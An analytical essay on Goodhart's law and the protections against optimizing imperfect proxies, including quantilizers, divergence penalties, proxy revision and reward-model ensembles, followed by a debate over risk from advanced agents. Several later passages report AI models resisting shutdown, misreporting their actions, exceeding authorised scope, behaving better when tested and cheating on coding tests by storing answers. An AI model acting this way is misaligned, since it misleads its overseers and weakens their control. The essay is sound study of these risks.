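Jessica Taylor proposed agents called quantilizers, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute summarized in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would choose each option. The agent ranks the options by proxy utility and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. The agent imitates the source when q is 1, and as q shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximizer limited to options the source might choose.

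The method limits harm even if nobody knows what the harm is. Let D(a) be the base probability of option a and Q(a) the quantilizer's probability. Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution multiplies the probability of any option by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that the proxy leaves out, and it is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times the expected harm that the person would, and one that draws from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

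Suppose the base distribution for Cross and colleagues' railway junction with twenty switches gives each of the 1,048,576 settings the same probability. If the utility function wrongly ranks the crash highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it about once in 10,500 attempts, while a maximizer would cause it every time.

Lowering q raises the proxy score but also raises the upper limit on how much harm can result. In the next table, proxy scores under the base distribution follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the person's choices cause an average of 0.01 units of harm that the proxy omits.

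| q | Average proxy score | Highest expected harm | Guaranteed average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is highest when q is about 0.025. But choosing q this way requires an estimate of the harm the person does. If that harm were 0.1 instead of 0.01, a quantilizer with q = 0.025 would guarantee only −1.66.

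*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no strategy has a better guarantee than quantilization when the proxy can overrate options but not underrate them. The guarantee weakens if the proxy can also underrate options. Suppose half of a person's usual actions do 100 units of good that the proxy omits, and the other half do 100 units of harm. On average the person does no net harm, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might draw only from the harmful half. If the benefits the proxy omits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee.

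The drawback of a quantilizer is that it rarely does anything its base distribution makes very unlikely. If a researcher would think of a certain cure once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 finds it at most once in ten million, even if it scores highest on the proxy. The same limit makes a quantilizer unlikely to build a maximizer to do its work, provided people would almost never build one.

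The limit on harm also weakens over many decisions. If an agent draws from the top 10% of actions at each of ten steps, it may make some sequences of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as they were under the trusted distribution. Drawing once from the top 10% of complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution over whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a variant for policies that act over many steps.

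The LessWrong forum entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers more as a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests a natural way to build one, by sampling from a generative model with suitable conditions. Best-of-n sampling, which Gao and colleagues used, has a similar limit. An answer can be chosen only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under the base model. The expected harm from choosing the best of 100 answers is therefore at most 100 times the base model's.

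Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, when the goal was to move forward without falling. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human games. They had higher true scores than a maximizer in all three games, but only the hopping-robot quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly did better than plain imitation. In pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One difficulty is that a learning program only approximates the distribution it should draw from, and it may have few examples to learn from, since the top tenth of Carey's 380 pinball games is only 38 games.

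### Staying close to a base policy

Penalizing a policy for departing from a base policy also limits how hard it maximizes an imperfect utility. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) worked out in *Correlated Proxies* when such a penalty protects true utility. They call a proxy r-correlated if its reward has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

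One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The aim is to shorten commutes, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But self-driving cars trained on the proxy learned to block the slip road onto the motorway. Traffic on the motorway sped up, while the drivers stuck behind the self-driving cars waited indefinitely.

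Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often the new policy takes its actions than the base policy did. It is the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the base policy's for each action in each situation, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1.

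The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By a standard inequality, a policy can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. The remainder can therefore contribute at most √((1 − r²) × χ²) to the proxy's gain, and any gain beyond that must come from true reward.

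For a quantilizer that keeps a fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1. Suppose proxy scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.71, as in the earlier example where true utility and error were equally spread. Keeping the best half raises the proxy by 0.80 standard deviations and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.13. Keeping the best tenth raises the proxy by 1.75, but the bound then allows a true loss of up to 0.52. A better proxy allows stronger selection, since with an r of 0.9, keeping the best tenth would guarantee a gain of at least 0.50.

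This divergence also fixes the problem that Kwa and colleagues found with the usual Kullback-Leibler penalty when scores are heavy-tailed. As long as base scores have a finite standard deviation, a given gain requires some minimum χ². In the earlier example, the policy that gave answers scoring above 1,000 one time in a thousand had a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.014, but its χ² is about 4,700. The policy that gave answers scoring above a million one time in a million has a χ² of about 4.7 million.

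Developers usually set the penalty by comparing how likely the two policies are to take each action in a given situation. But small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment with a proxy that favoured spending less on insulin, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also compare how often each policy reaches each situation. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent.

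They tested the penalties in five simulations. In the tomato example, a robot earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler because every plant appears watered from there. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, usual penalty | Proxy, χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
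| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not given |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training made every policy worse than its base policy. The χ² penalty prevented this and did better than the usual penalty in all five settings, though only slightly for the chatbot. In the traffic and insulin simulations, it achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, where the proxy omits political cost, it achieved only 11%. Staying near a base policy can keep an omitted attribute from getting much worse, but it gives the agent no information about how to improve it.

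The results also favour the penalties somewhat, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths of each and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who has only the proxy can't choose the strength this way. The designer could use the theorem to set the strength based on r, but estimating r requires measuring some true rewards under the base policy.

### Holding omitted attributes constant

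Designers could instead stop omitted attributes from falling. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an agent that keeps each omitted attribute at its present level, which in effect raises the attribute's floor to that level. They assume that the proxy agrees with true utility as long as these attributes don't change. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, so maximizing the proxy can't leave people worse off.

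In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, suppose both start at 2 and the agent maximizes only happiness. If the agent must keep beauty at 2, it raises happiness to 4, and the true utility is 6. Without that constraint, the true utility is 4.25.

The restriction also rules out worthwhile trades. The recommender system that starts with diversity and well-being at 7 each, and revenue and engagement quality at 1 each, already uses its whole budget. If it must hold diversity and well-being constant, it can't improve anything, and true utility stays at 16. Trading some diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement quality would have raised true utility to 20.

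The greater difficulty is that designers cannot tell an agent to preserve attributes they have not listed. Some researchers have therefore proposed limiting the agent's total effect on the world. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recount, Armstrong and Levinstein suggested in 2017 that the agent receive a large penalty for the difference between the world with it and the world without it. But the designers must still decide how to measure that difference. Repainting a thousand letterboxes changes more objects than poisoning one well, so a penalty based on the number of changed objects would be larger for the repainting. Weighting changes by how much they matter would require the very knowledge the designers lack.

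### Revising the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This doesn't help if people know only that the agent raises the proxy, because the agent might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone can react. Switching the agent off immediately has the best worst case, but it gains nothing.

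They therefore assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy. People then choose a proxy of the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the utility gained per extra unit of resources. Near the starting point, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources to where they add more utility. As an attribute grows, its sensitivity falls, so people must choose a new proxy before the old one starts to lower true utility.

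In the recommender system, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement quality are the right proxy until all four attributes reach 5, when their sensitivities are equal.

Revising the proxy can reliably reach the best state if the agent also holds the attributes outside the proxy constant. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes. In the recommender system, the agent could first trade diversity for revenue until both are at 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best state if utility and costs are smooth, returns don't increase, and their compactness condition holds.

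The guarantee holds only within a limited distance of the starting point, so people must also review the agent often enough, and more often if it is faster. The agent must not interfere with these reviews.

Neth objects that this remedy requires the same measurements the designers lacked when they settled for a proxy. They left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure. To revise the proxy, they would need to know both the level of community well-being and how much true utility depends on it. If they knew that for every attribute, they could have used the true utility from the start.

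His objection is decisive for attributes nobody can measure, but weaker for those that are just expensive to measure. A company can't survey its users' well-being every time it ranks a post, but it could do so twice a year and adjust the proxy to match the results. Deciding which attributes to include also requires only ranking them by sensitivity, and people find it easier to rank attributes than to state exact trade-offs.

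### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests a less demanding rule, which he calls chill optimization. People build the best proxy they can and let the agent maximize it. If true utility starts to fall, they stop the agent and look for a better proxy. They only need to know whether things are getting better or worse, and don't have to measure true utility or any sensitivity. Karwowski and colleagues' early-stopping rule is similar but requires an estimate of how wrong the proxy could be.

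The rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since true utility may fall from the outset. It also depends on people noticing the decline in time. If happiness and beauty both start at 3, someone who notices the decline immediately can stop the agent while true utility is still close to its peak of 6.58. But if people notice only when beauty has fallen to 1, true utility is 5.17, below the initial 6.

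Neth gives several reasons why people might notice problems late or misread what they see. Optimization may have delayed effects or affect things nobody can measure. True utility may also fall because of a natural disaster or a hostile competitor while the agent is doing good, and stopping the agent would then make things worse. Even people who recognise the problem may have legal or institutional reasons to continue, and the agent might resist being switched off. Neth still thinks it is easier to build an agent that people can switch off than to find the best proxy for every state of the world.

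### Using several candidate utilities

Designers who are unsure which utility function is right can give the agent several candidates and have it maximize their average. For weighted sums, this is the same as averaging the weights. Suppose the official who divides the town's budget has two candidate functions, one with the true weights and one that omits water. As before, scores are logarithmic and every item gets at least a thousandth of the budget.

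| Probability given to the candidate with water | Share spent on water | Loss, as a budget cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 59% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 52% |
| 10% | 2% | 26% |
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% |

Assigning even a modest probability to water mattering prevents much of the loss, because the first pounds spent on water do the most good, but a probability of 1% barely helps.

The official could instead choose the budget that minimizes his largest loss under any candidate. He would then spend about 7.6% on water and lose the equivalent of a budget cut of about 7.6%, whichever candidate was right. This rule needs no probabilities, but it can be very cautious. If he added a candidate for every attribute that might matter, he would have to spread the budget thinly to protect against all of them.

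Both methods require comparable units. Multiplying one candidate's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its ranking of the options, but lets it dominate the average.

Developers apply the same idea to reward models. Neth cites a 2023 finding by Coste and colleagues that ensembles, or groups of models used together, help reduce over-optimization. Averaging works best when the models make different mistakes, because adding more models can't remove the error they share. Suppose again that true utility and each model's error follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the chooser searches a million options. One model leads to an option with a true utility of 3.4. The average of five models leads to 4.4 if their errors are independent, but only 3.8 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

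Averaging gives less protection against heavy-tailed errors. With the heavy-tailed distribution used earlier, the average of five independent errors still exceeds 10 for about one option in 120,000, usually because a single model has a very large error. If the chooser instead judges each option by its lowest score, an option is overrated by more than 10 only if all five models overrate it by more than 10, and the chance of that is less than one in 10¹⁸. But this method also rejects a good option if one model badly underrates it.

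Combining candidate utility functions, by any method, doesn't protect an attribute that all of them omit. Suppose a builder uses ten rating systems for blocks of flats, and none includes soundproofing. As in Theorem 1, trading soundproofing for attributes they do include can raise all ten ratings, and so their average and minimum, until soundproofing reaches its lowest possible level. The ten ratings may agree perfectly on the final design, so the builder can't rely on disagreement among them to reveal the omission.

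Wang and colleagues' two proxies had such a gap, because neither could detect factual errors. Combining them might have offset their different biases, but their average still would not distinguish a true answer about a real town from an otherwise identical answer about an invented one.

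## Whether advanced AI agents face small or large losses

How much an agent needs such protections depends partly on how wide the search for high scores is. Training searches among policies, and a running agent may also search among plans by thinking of several and comparing them. Either search can be wide while the other is narrow.

A cleaning robot that can meet ten situations, with four possible responses to each, has 4¹⁰ possible policies, or about a million. Training may in effect compare many of them, but the finished robot only looks up the response to each situation and does no searching while it cleans. A second robot has had no training, and before it moves it works out the result of every possible sequence of ten moves, with four choices at each. It also searches about a million options, but at run time. Dantzig's diet program was like the second robot, since it had no training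 and searched for a menu only when he ran it.

The timing of the search affects when errors appear. Suppose both robots get credit for dust that is out of sight. The trained robot may learn to sweep dust under the rug, and people can notice this before selling it. It won't invent a new trick in a house with different furniture. The planning robot could find tricks in every new house that never came up in testing.

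The two searches can also use different criteria. Training uses the score the developers chose, while a running agent compares plans by whatever standard it acquired in training, if it acquired one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that this standard will practically never match the developers' score exactly. A model may be too small to represent the best policy, its training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and training stops before it finds the best fit even to that sample. For example, a vision model trained on photographs of insects in nature may learn to associate insects with leaves, and so fail to recognise one against an unusual background.

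The case for expecting large losses from advanced agents has five premises:

1. The agent, or the training that produced it, selects from a very large number of options.
2. The selection comes close to maximizing a fixed criterion.
3. The criterion omits or mismeasures something that people value.
4. That thing competes with what the criterion rewards, and can fall far enough to do great harm.
5. People correct the problem too late.

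If all five premises are true, the loss will be large. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a 33% chance. At 95% each, the figure is 77%. A disaster doesn't always require all five, since a person choosing between two mushrooms can pick the poisonous one.

### How many options agents consider

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *An even deeper atheism* relates the danger of a wide search to the extremal form of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy agrees with the goal over familiar options but not over the far larger set that an extreme search covers. If the agreement breaks down completely, the option that the proxy ranks highest is worth no more, on average, than one picked at random. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument airtight, because it leaves open when and why the agreement fails. Kwa and colleagues' theorems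 about heavy-tailed errors partly explain this.

How bad a random option is depends on the set it comes from. A random arrangement of all the matter in the galaxy would contain almost nothing anyone values, while a random answer from a language model trained on human text is an ordinary answer.

Many current agents propose plans by generating text, and a model trained on human writing mostly proposes things that people would do. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ hundred-word plans are possible, but an agent that drafts ten and picks the best has compared only ten, so its search is narrow. If a strange plan turns up once in a billion drafts, the chance that it is among those ten is about one in 100 million.

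This protection weakens with heavy use. If people give the agent a billion tasks and it drafts ten plans for each, a strange plan with a one-in-a-billion chance per draft should turn up about ten times. Further training can also make rare plans common. If each round of reinforcement learning doubles the odds of a plan that scores well, 30 rounds raise those odds from one in a billion to about even. An agent that can try an action, see the result and adjust can also reach an unusual plan through a series of ordinary steps.

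Ordinary options can also be harmful. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. One of their examples is a student who gets good marks for homework by copying another student's answers. People have written a great deal about cheating, so a model trained on their writing can propose ways to cheat without much search.

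Developers can directly reduce the number of options. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. Removing access rules out many harmful plans even if no one corrects the score, but it also rules out useful ones.

### Whether agents maximize anything

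A large set of options does little harm if the agent does not optimize strongly over it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that useful AI systems will come close to maximizing a utility function. She describes a range of systems that control a room's temperature, from an ordinary thermostat to a system that would do anything to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, including buying research and building a mining empire. Exact maximization would take more computation than any physical system could do, so every real agent falls short of that extreme, and Grace thinks many useful ones could fall far short.

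Grace imagines a household robot that follows a huge number of "if this, then that" rules. It might tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to tidy or try to make its own behaviour more consistent. She also expects customers to avoid systems that maximize too hard if those systems do damage. She notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

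Customers have less reason to avoid a system if the damage falls on somebody else. Grace accepts this and expects the market to produce more goal-directed systems than would be best for society, though not necessarily extreme ones. She also concedes that there are pressures towards maximization. For example, a system that pursues a goal by itself saves its owner the work of deciding every step. She thinks nobody has established how strong these pressures are or how much maximization it would take to cause a disaster.

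Alex Turner and Garrett Baker accept that strongly maximizing an imperfect score would go badly, but think developers can avoid designing agents that do it. *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) compares two children. One wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave the same way. As the first child grows cleverer, he searches for anything his mother would rate highly and eventually finds things that have nothing to do with work. The second child has no reason to look for them, because fooling his mother wouldn't count as working hard.

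Turner and Baker therefore reject agents whose only aim is a high rating from a grader, and agents that search all possible plans for the one with the highest score. Both kinds seek out the grader's mistakes. By contrast, a man might think of five ways to spend the day with his brother and pick the one that sounds most fun. He uses his judgement of what sounds fun, but he doesn't search for a plan that would fool it.

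One critic replied that AI systems will have to plan anyway, so developers must find a way to make planning safe. The answer was that Turner and Baker's essay opposes certain designs, not planning itself. This is sound, but developers still have to work out how to give an agent the second child's motives. They usually instil a motive by training on a score, and the agent may learn a slightly different idea of hard work from the one they had in mind. It might then want plans that they would call mistakes.

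A trained agent's score can also cause harm even if the agent doesn't want a high score. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet hardly anyone tries to have as many children as possible. Training may likewise come close to maximizing a score but produce an agent that maximizes nothing. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, the models that learned to write "python" became almost useless at arithmetic, and habit alone could have caused this. An agent that acts from habit repeats the errors that training rewarded but doesn't look for new ones.

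Maier and colleagues' argument about training therefore supports one premise but weakens another. If training never finds the policy with the highest score, a trained agent probably won't share its developers' aims exactly. But the search for that policy is then also incomplete, and can stop before the worst damage occurs. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, an agent that stopped at 94% of the highest possible score did no harm overall.

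### Whether learned criteria leave things out

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless something with detailed human values shapes it. His examples are minds that lack only one part of human values.

| What the mind lacks | The future it brings about |
|---|---|
| Boredom | It repeats one perfect experience for ever |
| The idea that feelings should be about something real | It feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends, but has done neither |
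| Any concern for subjective experience | It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them |

He concluded that for some parts of human value, though not necessarily all, "a single blow" would destroy everything. He also rejected the idea that any advanced mind would acquire the missing part by itself. He thought that the human dislike of repetition is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible maximizers would explore until they had found a good option and then repeat the best one forever.

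All three examples leave an attribute out of the utility function entirely, and Grace objects that this is little evidence about the effect of smaller errors. She writes that human faces would be fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose doesn't look like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but a program that has learned from many photographs doesn't. Almost none of the computer-generated faces she had seen on one website were badly malformed. Similarly, someone who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, but Grace expects a system that learns from a large amount of human data to make smaller errors.

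Omitting attributes can cause a much larger loss than misweighting them. Suppose a hundred attributes matter equally and utility is logarithmic, as in the town's budget. If a learned criterion typically gets each weight wrong by about 20%, with errors in both directions, the loss is equivalent to a budget cut of about 2%. If it instead omits ten of the attributes, and each of those receives only the minimum of a millionth of the budget, the loss is equivalent to a cut of 56%.

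However, the programs that impressed Grace generate typical faces rather than searching all possible pictures for the one that scores highest on a learned measure of how face-like a picture is. Such a search would select for the measure's errors as well as for faces. Her comparison is therefore more reassuring about agents that imitate people than about agents that search hard for high scores.

Learning from people also doesn't guarantee that every attribute gets some weight. If two attributes always rise and fall together in the data, as insects and leaves did in the photographs, a system may learn to value the wrong one. Judges also can't reward attributes that are hidden from them. For example, Wang and colleagues' proxies missed factual errors.

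Grace adds that small errors may be acceptable even if they never disappear. People would probably still disagree about values after long reflection, so human values occupy a region instead of a single point. An AI system whose values fell inside that region would be no worse, on average, than a future run by other people. She says she can't describe a utility function that would be disastrous yet close enough to a human one for an AI system to learn it by mistake.

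Carlsmith's essay has a possible example, though he uses it for another purpose. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about suffering. The two groups would agree about most everyday choices, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would be content to leave it empty. This doesn't fully answer Grace, because negative utilitarians give happiness a weight of zero, so the example is another case of leaving a value out.

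Carlsmith argues that the argument for fragility applies to people too. Some of his friends would be happy to repeat the best possible experience forever, or to live inside a machine that supplies pleasant illusions, and Yudkowsky counts both as ruined futures. If every small difference were fatal under extreme optimization, nearly everyone's ideal future would be worthless to everyone else, and perhaps even to the same person after a book had slightly changed their mind. Carlsmith instead expects that a great many people would produce futures far better than worthless. Anyone who agrees with him about people has to explain why an AI system's errors would do more damage than the differences between people do. Those errors may well be larger or of another kind, but that is a claim about particular systems and doesn't follow from the argument for fragility alone.

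Jenner and Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that existing work already answers Grace's objections, or that a slightly different form of the argument avoids them. They think current methods are probably not good enough to prevent a catastrophe. For a learned criterion, isolated errors, like the one about the train crash in Cross and colleagues' railway junction, can indeed replace forgotten attributes in the argument if the search is wide enough to find them.

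### Whether the neglected thing can fall far

An agent maximizing a score will reduce something the score omits only if doing so helps raise the score. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Their aims are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but they still conflict if both projects need energy and there isn't enough for both. An agent that can always use more money, energy or computing power will compete for these resources with nearly everything people care about.

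Grace argues that only goals about the distant future give an agent much reason to gather resources on a large scale. A person who wants to win the timed chess game she is playing, for example, would be foolish to spend the time earning money for better chess lessons. This limit protects people from agents with short tasks, but much less from agents that companies use to run something for months.

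Society also limits the losses from bad values. Grace points out that people with very bad values usually don't do anything too terrible, because laws and other people's reactions make it not worth their while. She expects incentives to work less well on more capable creatures, but still to some extent.

Maier and colleagues think optimization itself will weaken such floors. An agent that people have switched off or restricted usually scores lower, so training for high scores favours policies that avoid this. They mention experiments in which models tried to copy themselves or avoid a shutdown. Developers could penalize such behaviour, but they reply that nobody can define it precisely, and that training wouldn't make agents follow a definition perfectly anyway.

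The penalty doesn't need to be as precise as that reply implies. Even a rough penalty gives obedience some weight, and too low a weight can be far better than none. The town that gave water half its proper weight lost only the equivalent of 4% of its budget. A more serious weakness is that the penalty applies only to resistance that the developers notice. Training against visible resistance could leave hidden resistance untouched or even favour it.

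### Whether correction comes in time

Maier and colleagues also argue that people can't know in advance when to stop optimizing. They rely on results similar to Kwa and colleagues', in which the effect of selection depends on whether the proxy's error has a heavier tail than the true goal. In some of these results, further selection lowers the goal's expected value, sometimes without limit. Since nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure the error's tail or find the point at which selection starts to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization, such as ending training early or restricting model size.

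They call the harmful case a plausible default, because an error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves out. That makes harm possible but not necessarily likely. They acknowledge that the mathematical results cover only particular families of distributions. A decline in true utility also needn't end in catastrophe. In the earlier example with independent heavy-tailed errors, even searching a million options did no worse than choosing at random.

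Their remedy has the same problem as the systems they criticise. If people can't locate the breaking point, they can't be sure that a given limit is below it, and a limit low enough to be certainly safe might rule out most of the benefit. However, people can sometimes tell that things have started to get worse, even if they couldn't have predicted when.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, announced in late September 2026, is an example. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. In some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut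 After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports one improvement, that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became hard.

The decision came in time for GPT-6.1 Astra's intended users. It shows that a developer can measure something people care about, notice that it has declined, and give up a planned launch because of it. Developers can also correct course earlier. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it held back certain larger training runs for longer.

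The test results also fit the premise that things a score leaves out compete with what it rewards. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. But OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause of the decline, so nobody had shown that training for persistence was responsible. More capable models don't always get worse in this way either. OpenAI says the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was better at staying within its authorised scope than GPT-5.6 Sol.

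There is also no sign that the model's honesty or obedience had fallen to the lowest possible level. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, without saying which ones or by how much. Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a moderate shortfall.

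Testing before release can miss harm for several reasons. Tests cover only what somebody thought to test, so they miss any attribute that nobody has listed. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated. Some harm, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, happens before anyone decides whether to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests.

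Withholding one version also doesn't end the search. OpenAI kept refining the underlying model after scrapping GPT-6.1 and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. If developers revise a model until it passes, they select for passing the tests. Suppose a safety test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5% of the time, and developers try ten revisions, none of which removes the danger. If the test's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one revision passes is about 40%. A pass is therefore weaker evidence of safety when it follows many failures, unless the developers know what they fixed or use new tests. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't necessarily dangerous, since OpenAI's revisions may have fixed the problem.

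### Three agents

The premises apply very differently to an agent that chooses among twenty hotels, one that writes code scored by tests, and one that manages a company's budget for months.

| Premise | Twenty hotels | Code scored by tests | Company budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very many options | No, if it can only book | Yes | Yes |
| Close to maximizing a fixed criterion | Yes | Often | Depends on the design |
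| Something omitted or mismeasured | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| It competes and can fall far | It competes, but can't fall far | Yes, on untested inputs | Yes |
| Correction too late | Rarely | Depends on the review | Quite possibly |

The hotel agent may rank hotels only by price, location and guest ratings, and so pick a cheap one above a nightclub. But nobody designed the hotels to maximize the agent's score, so the worst result is the worst hotel on the list. Suppose true utility and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best of twenty hotels then has an average true utility of 1.87, compared with 1.32 for the agent's pick and 0 for a hotel chosen at random. The traveller can also usually cancel the booking.

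This reassurance depends on what else the agent can do. If it can write emails, it has far more than twenty options, because it could invent a medical condition to get a better room or threaten a hotel with bad reviews to get a discount. Whether it would do either depends more on its training than on the length of the list.

The coding agent chooses from an enormous number of possible programs. Suppose it has to write a function of two whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, which has a million possible inputs, and twenty tests check the result. A program that only stores the twenty expected answers passes every test but may fail on the other 999,980 inputs. Those failures don't affect the score, and storing answers can be easier than solving the problem. The cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol shows that agents do take such shortcuts.

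This error is easy to catch. If a reviewer runs the program on one new random input, the stored answers fail with a probability of 99.998%. By contrast, a hundred random tests would have only about a 0.01% chance of finding a security flaw that one input in a million triggers, and an attacker who reads the code might find it in an afternoon. The loss from a coding agent's errors therefore depends on how rare and how harmful they are, and on whether anyone reviews the code before people rely on it.

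The budget agent comes closest to satisfying all five premises. It can move money in tiny amounts, sign contracts and hire people, and each decision creates new options. If its score is quarterly profit, maintenance, staff morale and pollution count only to the extent that they affect that quarter's profit. Grace's summary of the case for AI risk includes a similar agent, whose only goal is to maximize a company's revenue. The agent benefits the company for a while, then gains enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly harm society.

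An agent that only advises on the budget, or follows rules as a cautious accountant would, may never maximize profit. But if many companies try different agents and each switches to whichever has reported the highest profits, together they search among policies much as training does, even if no single agent searches hard.

Correction is difficult because the damage may come slowly. Suppose the agent cuts maintenance by 10% every month. A manager who compares each month's budget with the previous month's sees a modest change, but after a year maintenance is at 28% of its original level. Comparing each budget with the original would reveal the decline much sooner, though the machines may already have begun to fail by then. The owners can lose at most what they invested, but there is no such limit on the losses of people who live downstream of a neglected chemical works.

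The owners could forbid the agent to let any department's budget fall more than 10% below its level at the start of the year. That would protect maintenance, but not the workers' willingness to report problems, which isn't in the accounts.
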